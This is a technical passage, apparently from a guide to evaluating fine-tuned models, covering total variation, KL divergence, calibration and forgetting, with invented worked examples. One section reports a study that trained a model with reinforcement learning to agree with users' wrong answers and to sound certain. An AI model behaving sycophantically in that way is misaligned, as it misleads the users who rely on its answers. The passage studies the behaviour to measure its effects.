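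In that study, DPO did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and it sometimes restored abilities that the earlier training had weakened. Zhu and colleagues' DPO model, however, lost most of its arithmetic ability. The two studies used different starting models and data, which may explain the contrast, but a developer still can't rely on a training method's reputation when deciding which tasks to test.

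## Measuring shifts in confidence

Accuracy and flip rates depend only on the answers a model gives, so they don't show whether fine-tuning has made the model more or less sure of the same answers. These shifts in confidence matter to any system that acts on confidence, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person. They can also be an early sign that a little more training would change an answer.

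### One photograph before and after fine-tuning

In this invented case, the company's classifier assigns a photograph of a mug to one of three categories. The table gives the classifier's probabilities for the two cleaned versions.

| Cleaned by | Mug | Bowl | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The answer is "mug" both times, so the photograph doesn't count as a flip. But if the company has a person check every photograph with a confidence below 0.8, somebody now has to check this one.

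Write $p$ for the original probabilities and $q$ for the new ones. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\frac{0.35+0.34+0.01}{2}=0.35 .$$

The total variation distance between the model's output distributions before and after fine-tuning is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For example, if there are three categories and fine-tuning moves 0.35 of the probability from "mug" to the other two, the distance is 0.35.

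KL divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio $p_i/q_i$ and weights it by the original probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\approx 0.443-0.114-0.009=0.32\ \text{nats}.$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.50 nats instead, so anyone reporting the value has to state which model comes first. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the first.

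The log-probability gap between the top two categories measures how close the answer is to changing. It falls from $\ln(0.90/0.06)\approx 2.7$ to $\ln(0.55/0.40)\approx 0.3$, and at zero the two categories would be tied.

Neither distance is enough to tell whether the answer changed on a single input. Suppose the probabilities for another photograph go from 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 to 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. The answer changes, although total variation is only 0.02 and KL divergence is about 0.0008 nats. The mug kept its category because that category started with a large lead.

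Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top choice can change only if total variation is at least half the margin between the two leading options. For the two to change places, the old leader's loss of probability and the new leader's gain must together cover the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. The mug's margin was 0.84, so no shift with a total variation below 0.42 could have changed its category.

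### From shifted probabilities to changed decisions

Felicio studied how many decisions change, on average, for a given shift in probabilities. A decision changes when the most probable next token changes, whether or not there is a right answer. The study covered 19 open language models and 802 altered copies of them. Most of the copies were compressed, for example by storing weights with fewer bits, setting some weights to zero or removing whole layers, but some had random noise added to their weights.

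Felicio compared each copy with its original using teacher forcing, so both predicted every token from the same preceding words. The share of changed decisions was a median of 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 would usually mean about four changed decisions in every 100 tokens. This estimate needs no constant fitted to a particular model or text.

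KL divergence needs more care because the number of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, narrowing their log-probability gap by 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL divergence of 0.0012 nats. Narrowing it by 0.2 doubles the total variation to 0.049 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.0049 nats. The chance that a shift reverses which option is more likely grows in proportion to the shift, so it follows total variation rather than KL divergence.

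Reporting only KL divergence can therefore exaggerate an improvement. One family of models in the study had gone through quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model for storage with fewer bits. Compared with ordinary compression, these models had 29% to 57% as much KL divergence but 55% to 77% as many changed decisions.

Taking the square root of KL isn't enough to make readings comparable. Felicio divided the share of changed decisions by the square root of the average KL for 54 combinations of model and text, and the results ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. An average KL of 0.01 nats could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3 to nearly 6 changed tokens per 100.

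Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, while in another text one token in ten has 0.1 nats and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01 nats. In Felicio's data, the total variation at a token was usually a little under half the square root of its KL. The average total variation is therefore about 0.05 for the first text and 0.015 for the second, so we should expect about three times as many changed decisions in the first.

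Felicio measures this effect as

$$J=\frac{\text{average of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{average of }\mathrm{KL}_t}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at token $t$. If every token has the same divergence, $J$ is 1, and it falls as the divergence becomes concentrated in fewer tokens. In the second imaginary text it is 0.32. It was 0.38 on solutions to school mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and 0.75 on ordinary encyclopedia text. Differences in $J$ accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion from KL to decisions.

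This matters when a developer compares figures from different tests. Felicio took pairs of altered models whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%. When both models came from the same original and were tested on the same text, KL ranked them wrongly in only 0.2% of cases. When the originals and texts could both differ, KL ranked them wrongly in 10.8% of cases and total variation in 1.3%. KL is fine for choosing between two fine-tuned versions of one model on one test set, but total variation is the better figure to publish.

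### Why the ratio is close to one

No theorem requires total variation and decision changes to be about equal. The half-margin rule sets an upper limit on decision changes, but the altered models' decision changes were typically only 16% of that limit. Felicio's explanation starts from a simplified case in which only two tokens compete at each position.

Let $g$ be the log-probability gap between the two tokens, and suppose that compression moves every gap by a small amount $d$, up or down with equal chance. The top token changes only where the gap was smaller than $d$ and the movement was downward. If a share $\rho$ of positions falls within each nat of gap, this happens at $\rho d/2$ of them. The top token's probability is $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and moving the gap by $d$ changes it by about $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))\,d$, which is the total variation at that position. Adding this up over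 all gaps, if all are equally common, gives

$$\rho d\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg=\frac{\rho d}{2},$$

the same number as before.

Real text differs from this case in two ways. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which lowers total variation relative to the number of decision changes. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation. These effects nearly cancel because both are stronger when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

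### Does the ratio hold for fine-tuned models?

Felicio did not test ordinary fine-tuning and warns against assuming the results apply to it. The calculation above depends on gaps moving up as often as down. Compression comes close to meeting this condition, since about half of the movements went each way where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Fine-tuning can move the gaps mostly one way, as it can with flips, so the ratio could be far from one.

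Suppose fine-tuning doubles all of a model's log-probability gaps. The mug's original probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 become about 0.994, 0.004 and 0.002. Total variation is 0.09, but the decision doesn't change for this or any other input, so the ratio of decision changes to total variation is zero. Now suppose fine-tuning makes a language model write "cannot" instead of "can't". Wherever the probability of "cannot" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and that of "can't" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the decision changes but total variation is only 0.02, so the ratio is 50.

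Even among compressed models, the ratio varies. Felicio wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on Python code. The ratio held for all eight, between 0.98 and 1.05, but three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of them. In another test, on three models outside the original study, the ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 compressed versions. But the typical ratio on code fell slightly below 1 for one model and to 0.91 for another.

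A developer who can run both models should count the changed decisions directly, which takes no extra computation. Total variation is still worth recording because it also captures shifts that have not yet changed a decision. A ratio of changed decisions to total variation far below one would suggest that fine-tuning has changed the model's confidence more than its choices.

At 16-bit precision, the two highest-scoring tokens were tied at about 1% of positions in a typical test, so rounding could decide which one counted as the top choice. Felicio therefore recomputed the final scores at 32-bit precision for any analysis that depended on small gaps. The study also compared only the original model's 64 most probable tokens individually and grouped the rest together, which usually understated total variation by about 0.1%, but in some cases by 7% or more.

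Total variation matters directly in speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. This saves time if the larger model accepts most of the tokens. When the models sample their tokens, the probability of acceptance is exactly one minus the total variation between them. Felicio measured total variation by teacher forcing for 43 pairs of models and predicted their acceptance rates with an average error of about 1%. A company that fine-tunes the larger model but keeps the old draft model could use the same measurement to find out how much speed it will lose.

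These measures don't show whether the changed decisions do any harm. Felicio compressed a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in two ways that gave the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One version lost 33.3 points of accuracy, and the other gained 4.8.

### How much can a score change?

A small distance between two models does limit how far their average scores can differ. Let $f(y)$ be the score for output $y$, between 0 and 1, and suppose that both models sample their outputs. Fine-tuning then changes the average score by

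$$\sum_y \big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\,f(y).$$

The increase is largest when $f$ is 1 for every output that became more probable and 0 for all others. The sum then contains only the gains in probability. Total gains equal total losses, so the gains add up to half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation. The same argument applies to a decrease. For the mug, a score that rewarded only "bowl" and "jar" would rise from 0.10 to 0.45, a change of exactly 0.35.

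Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then connects total variation to KL divergence:

$$|\text{change in average score}|\;\leq\;\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\leq\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

With 0.32 nats, the right-hand side is 0.40, not much above the true limit of 0.35.

This argument applies to models that sample their outputs. A model that always picks its top choice can lose a whole point on an input where the probabilities barely moved, as with the photograph that went from 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.50.

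The bound is much less useful for long text. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts sampled from the first model in the formula. If it is 0.01 nats per token, a text of 200 tokens has 2 nats, and the bound is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 200\times 0.01}=1 .$$

A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Another inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\leq\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, always stays below 1, but here it gives 0.93, which is hardly better. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a change of at most one percentage point over 200 tokens only if the divergence is no more than a millionth of a nat per token.

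Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, give a version of this bound for fine-tuned language models. They use it to support the idea that distance from the original model predicts forgetting. Their bound is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts, which is twice the one above. According to their proof sketch, the score can change by up to twice the total variation. That factor of two would be necessary for scores from −1 to 1, but their theorem is about scores from 0 to 1, so it is correct but weaker than it needs to be. The table compares the two bounds at 0.01 nats per token.

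| Length in tokens | Total KL in nats | Limit $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | Published limit $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The published limit already excludes nothing at 50 tokens. Khan and colleagues also put the fine-tuned model first in the KL divergence, while Felicio puts the original first. Pinsker's inequality holds for either order because total variation is symmetric, but the two orders give different values. For the mug, the divergence in Khan and colleagues' order is 0.50 nats, so the published limit is about 1, which excludes nothing even for a single photograph.

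The bound allows for the worst case, in which the score depends on exactly those outputs whose probability changed. In a real language model, much of the probability shift is between different wordings of the same answer, so a bound that rules nothing out is not evidence that performance has suffered. For long outputs, a developer has to measure the score itself.

### Calibration

The distances described so far measure how much a model's confidence has changed, but not whether the new confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

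The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

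The next table applies this to the company's 10,000 photographs, with invented numbers. To keep it short, all the confidences fall into three bins.

| Confidence | Photographs before | Average confidence | Right | Photographs after | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 8,500 | 0.97 | 97% | 9,000 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 85% | 600 | 0.85 | 80% |
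| 0.5 to 0.6 | 500 | 0.55 | 61% | 400 | 0.55 | 65% |

After fine-tuning, the top bin has a gap of 0.02 and holds 90% of the photographs, so it contributes $0.9\times0.02=0.018$. The other two bins add 0.003 and 0.004, so the ECE is 0.025, up from 0.003 before fine-tuning.

Accuracy has fallen only from 94.0% to 93.8%, as in the company's earlier comparison. But if the company accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9 without a human check, it now accepts 360 wrong answers, up from 255.

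*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of ECE itself. The result depends on how the tester chooses the bins. ECE can also be close to zero for a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. A classifier that gave 0.94 for every photograph and was right 94% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the errors.

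Other measures avoid that problem. The Brier score is the average of $(\hat p-y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "mug" is correct, that photograph's contribution rises from 0.01 to about 0.20. Because each input contributes separately, a developer can compare two models' Brier scores input by input. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if fine-tuning raises them all without changing that order.

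ECE also tends to be too high on small test sets, because every chance deviation counts as an error. In a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be about 3 points off. A perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 such answers split evenly across ten bins would therefore have an ECE of around 0.03. Interpreting a small difference in ECE between the original and fine-tuned models requires a confidence interval for that difference.

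Developers can rarely look up the original model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although all nine gave many other benchmark scores.

### Higher accuracy and worse calibration after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six open models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). They ran each tuned model with the same plain prompt as its original, then with its usual chat format.

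| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
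| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate, by 3.7 points on average, but less well calibrated. ECE rose by an average of 0.131 with the plain prompt and 0.158 with the chat format. These increases are far too large to be the small-sample effect described above. A developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the decline in calibration.

Measured confidence also depends on how the tester asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models an answer and asked whether it was correct. The average probability of "true" was about 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The method of measuring confidence should therefore also be the same for both models.

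Instruction tuning changes a model much more broadly than most fine-tuning does. It also often combines supervised training on example answers with reinforcement learning, so these results can't show which of the two caused the damage.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

In theory, reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. If 70% of the training answers to some kind of question are "yes", supervised training has the lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If training instead rewards every correct answer, the model gets the most reward by always answering "yes", which pushes the probability towards 1.

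Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument and test it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies of it on the same data using supervised training, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that favours answers with a higher reward than others to the same prompt. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

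| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training was clearly best for calibration. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, so the results don't quite support the abstract's claim that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which could explain most of the drop for GRPO. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises by 2.4 points and its confidence stays the same, ECE should fall by about 0.024, and with GRPO it fell by 0.028.

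The experiment provides little evidence about spillover, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests. The training data even included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, which was how the researchers measured confidence on three of the tasks.

Better calibration can disrupt a system built around the original model. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in answering a trivia question fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the original model looked up documents for 30.6% of questions and the supervised version for 83.5%, so a company that kept the old threshold would have paid for almost three times as many searches. The original's confidences were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the supervised version's were spread out between them. Accuracy without documents changed by less than 2 points.

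### Confidence from one epoch to the next

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines whether confidence stays useful as fine-tuning continues, across 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 ways of calculating confidence. The study uses the word calibration, but it measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, using a score called the prediction-rejection ratio. The score is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs first removes the worst ones first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding outputs at random.

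After fine-tuning, the ratio was lower in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and higher in 104 (47 significantly). The study concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted.

The even split is probably an artefact, though. Some of the 12 measures, such as the average log-probability of the output's tokens, rise when a model is more confident, while others, such as entropy, fall. For the model BART on the translation task, the ratio rose by 0.209 with token probability and fell by 0.208 with entropy. Across the 18 pairings of model and task, it rose in 13 with token probability and fell in the same 13 with entropy. We would expect this pattern if the study had treated high entropy as high confidence. With the signs corrected, ranking by confidence would have improved in most cases.

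Another problem with the comparison, which the study acknowledges, is that the unmodified models often weren't attempting the task, so their confidence may have meant little. The researchers therefore also compared the end of the first epoch with the end of training. The ratio fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of the falls were significant. The largest drop from one epoch to the next was 0.290, but with many hundreds of comparisons, chance may have contributed a lot to it.

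As training went on, the models tended to give higher probabilities to their outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. A confidence threshold set after two epochs may therefore let through more bad answers after ten. It is safest to measure confidence on the exact version users will get.

### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to reward one copy of Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts and for sounding certain. A second copy had ordinary supervised training on correct answers to trivia questions. Both copies and the original model then answered 1,000 MMLU questions.

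ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after supervised training and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The sycophantic model did not differ significantly from the original ($p=0.38$) or the supervised copy ($p=0.41$). Its 95% interval, 0.082 to 0.135, largely overlapped the original's, 0.075 to 0.126. These results do not show the collapse described in the paper's title.

Sycophancy training could still harm calibration despite this result. The training was short, and in two of three sampled prompts the model already corrected the planted answer before training, so the reward may have had little effect.

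Sahoo also tried to repair the calibration of all three models with matrix scaling, which learns a correction to the logarithms of the four answer probabilities from 200 questions with known answers. On the other 800 questions, ECE fell to 0.060 for the original model, 0.037 for the supervised copy and 0.042 for the sycophantic one. Accuracy also rose by 1.5 to 3 points, since the correction can change which answer has the highest probability. A developer who recalibrates a fine-tuned model this way therefore needs to repeat the comparison with the original.

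## Why fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour and how training can limit it

Most of the tests described so far look for changes on inputs that fine-tuning was supposed to leave alone. Fine-tuning usually causes such changes. In principle it could avoid them, because a large model has far more weights than it needs to fit a few new examples. A model with only two weights shows why it usually doesn't.

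### A model with two weights

Suppose a model's output is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and a developer wants the output for the input $(1,0)$ to rise by 1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights of this model in proportion to the training input, so it adds 1 to $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The output for $(0,1)$ stays the same, but the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ rises by 0.6. The output for $(3,0)$, which is further from the training input than either of these, rises by 3.

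A different adjustment would have protected $(0.6,0.8)$. If the developer adds 1 to $w_1$ and subtracts 0.75 from $w_2$, the output for $(1,0)$ still rises by 1, while the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ changes by $0.6-0.6=0$. This does less damage to that input even though the weights move a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. Gradient descent would not find this adjustment from the training example alone, because the gradient for $w_2$ is zero on that example. The developer would have to add $(0.6,0.8)$ to the training data, with the original output as its target. Even then, the output for $(0,1)$ would fall by 0.75. A model with more weights has more ways to protect several inputs at once.

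### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend this reasoning to non-linear models. They define spillover loss as

$$\mathrm{Spill}=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\hat\theta$ the fine-tuned weights, and $x$ an input of a kind that fine-tuning was not meant to affect. This is a distance metric, so it counts every change in the output, including improvements.

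Each fine-tuning example has a direction in which a small change to the weights alters the model's output fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights along combinations of these directions, and the set of all such combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space. In the two-weight model, this space contains only changes to $w_1$.

Tangent-space overlap, written $\gamma$, measures how much the weight movements available to fine-tuning change the model's outputs on other inputs. It is the smallest root-mean-square change in those outputs that can result from moving the weights by one unit in a direction fine-tuning can take. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every such direction will also change the other outputs.

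For a linear model, the bound takes two steps. Let $r$ be the list of changes that the fine-tuning examples require, and $\sigma$ the largest change in their outputs that one unit of weight movement can produce. Fitting the examples then takes a movement of at least $\|r\|/\sigma$. Each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$, so

$$\mathrm{Spill}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

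For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound with an unspecified constant in place of ½. They assume the weights move so little that the model behaves almost linearly along the way.

The formula also shows why a small weight change doesn't guarantee a small output change. If all outputs become ten times as sensitive to the weights, fitting the examples takes a tenth of the weight change, but each unit of change alters the outputs on other inputs ten times as much. Both $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ grow tenfold, so the bound stays the same.

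One experiment tested the idea on small models with two groups of synthetic inputs, A and B. The inputs in each group lay close to six directions in an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions the groups shared varied from zero to six. Each model was trained on both groups, then fine-tuned on 32 examples from A with altered labels. In a small attention model, spillover on B rose from 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. In a version with 100 examples, a penalty on weight movement made the weights move much less, but spillover was still large where the overlap was large.

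When the groups share all six directions, they contain the same kind of input, so a change on B is expected. The steady rise between the two extremes is more informative. In another experiment, spillover grew as the researchers spread B's inputs further from A's. They conclude that distance from the fine-tuning data does not protect against spillover. For the linear model, though, the growth is largely because larger inputs produce larger outputs, and the change grows in the same proportion.

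The theorem applies to squared error, but language models usually train on the log-probability of the right token. The theorem's bound is also strongest for a handful of examples. Each new example adds directions to the tangent space, so $\gamma$, the smallest response over all of them, cannot rise. The actual spillover could be far above the bound, so a bound near zero does not show that spillover is small. None of the experiments used a large language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that more work is needed to confirm the explanation for such models.

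### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a warning sign that developers can measure during training without listing everything the model could do before. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the comparison of calibration, mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

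The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task, with the original model as the first argument. The researchers tested this thoroughly on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and total variation accounted for 80%. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, which fits the argument that small weight changes do little to guarantee that behaviour is preserved. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

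In the digit task, any even digit counted as a right answer for an image of an even digit, so models with different outputs could all have perfect accuracy. For example, the original classifier might give an image of a 4 a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.4 in total for the odd digits. Fine-tuning could make it always right on that image by scaling the probabilities of "4" and "8" up to 0.83 and 0.17, or by making it always answer "8". The KL divergence KL(new ‖ original) is 0.51 nats for the rescaled probabilities and 2.30 nats for always answering "8".

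Reinforcement learning tends towards the rescaled answers, because it samples the model's own answers and makes the right ones more probable. Supervised training moves the model towards whatever answers its labels give. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the perfect model closest to the original. But the proof uses the KL divergence with the new model first, while their best predictor of forgetting puts the original first. With the original first, the divergence would be infinite for both perfect classifiers in the example, since neither gives any probability to odd digits. The proof therefore explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the original, but not why the divergence with the original first should predict forgetting.

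An experiment with the digit classifier gives more direct support. The researchers calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original model's answers and used them for supervised training. This model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. When they instead used a reinforcement-trained model's outputs as labels, supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on the answers the model learned to give rather than on the training algorithm.

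### Evidence against KL divergence as a predictor

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the prediction on models learning new facts from two collections of documents, one of invented news stories and one of biomedical texts. For two models, they calculated the correlation between KL divergence on the training documents and the drop in performance on two benchmarks.

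| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models further from the original forgot less. But none of the eight correlations is statistically significant. Each comes from only six runs, so it would have to be larger than about 0.81 in either direction. There was also less forgetting to predict with the biomedical texts. Ordinary fine-tuning on them left the Llama model's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25%.

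In a somewhat larger test, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026, *Retaining by Doing*) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across 18 combinations of model, new task and training method. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six pairings of model and task. KL divergence was much worse at ranking the two kinds of supervised training, since in four of the six pairings the supervised model with the larger divergence forgot less.

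A large KL divergence on the new task is therefore a reason to test old abilities more carefully, but a developer can't rely on it to choose between two similar training runs.

### Which abilities suffer most

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction-following, mathematics and programming. The models had largely gained these skills in post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27.4% on hard mathematics problems before post-training and 49.9% after. Fine-tuning on the news stories lowered the score to 24.5%.

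Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss from fine-tuning at between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models, and at 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3 8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3 8B's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the news stories raised it to 53.9%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. A developer with access to the pre-trained version can use this to decide what to test, because the abilities that differ most between the pre-trained and post-trained versions are probably the most fragile.

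### Training on another model's answers

Developers often use a larger model to write the answers for supervised training. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write them, kept only the correct ones, and compared the results of training with those from GRPO. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. All figures are percentage points.

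| Model | New task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
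| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The models also became much worse at ordinary conversation after supervised training. On a test that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before fine-tuning, 0% after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO.

Fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour partly because supervised training pushes hardest on the tokens the model gives the lowest probability. If the model gives the next token in a training answer a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. A token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Another model's answers contain more of these improbable tokens, and many of them reflect that model's style rather than the skill the developer wants to teach, so the weights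 have to change to reproduce the style as well as the skill.

Reinforcement learning avoids most of this forgetting by training on-policy, which means on answers that the current version of the model has just generated. Chen and colleagues tested its other differences from supervised training by removing them one at a time. Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare answers to the same prompt, learned less but forgot little.

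Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. A model trained only on its own right answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot roughly as much as one given supervised training. The protection against forgetting therefore did not come from learning from wrong answers.

However, the model's own answers help less if they are out of date. Chen and colleagues also tried generating all the training answers with the original model before training began. In three of six comparisons on their smaller models, this caused more forgetting than using answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training on the new task,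 with little or no forgetting.

This remedy takes computing time because the model has to keep generating new answers. It also needs a way to recognise the right ones, and it works best when the model already gets some right, since a model that never does has nothing to learn from.

### The two directions of KL divergence

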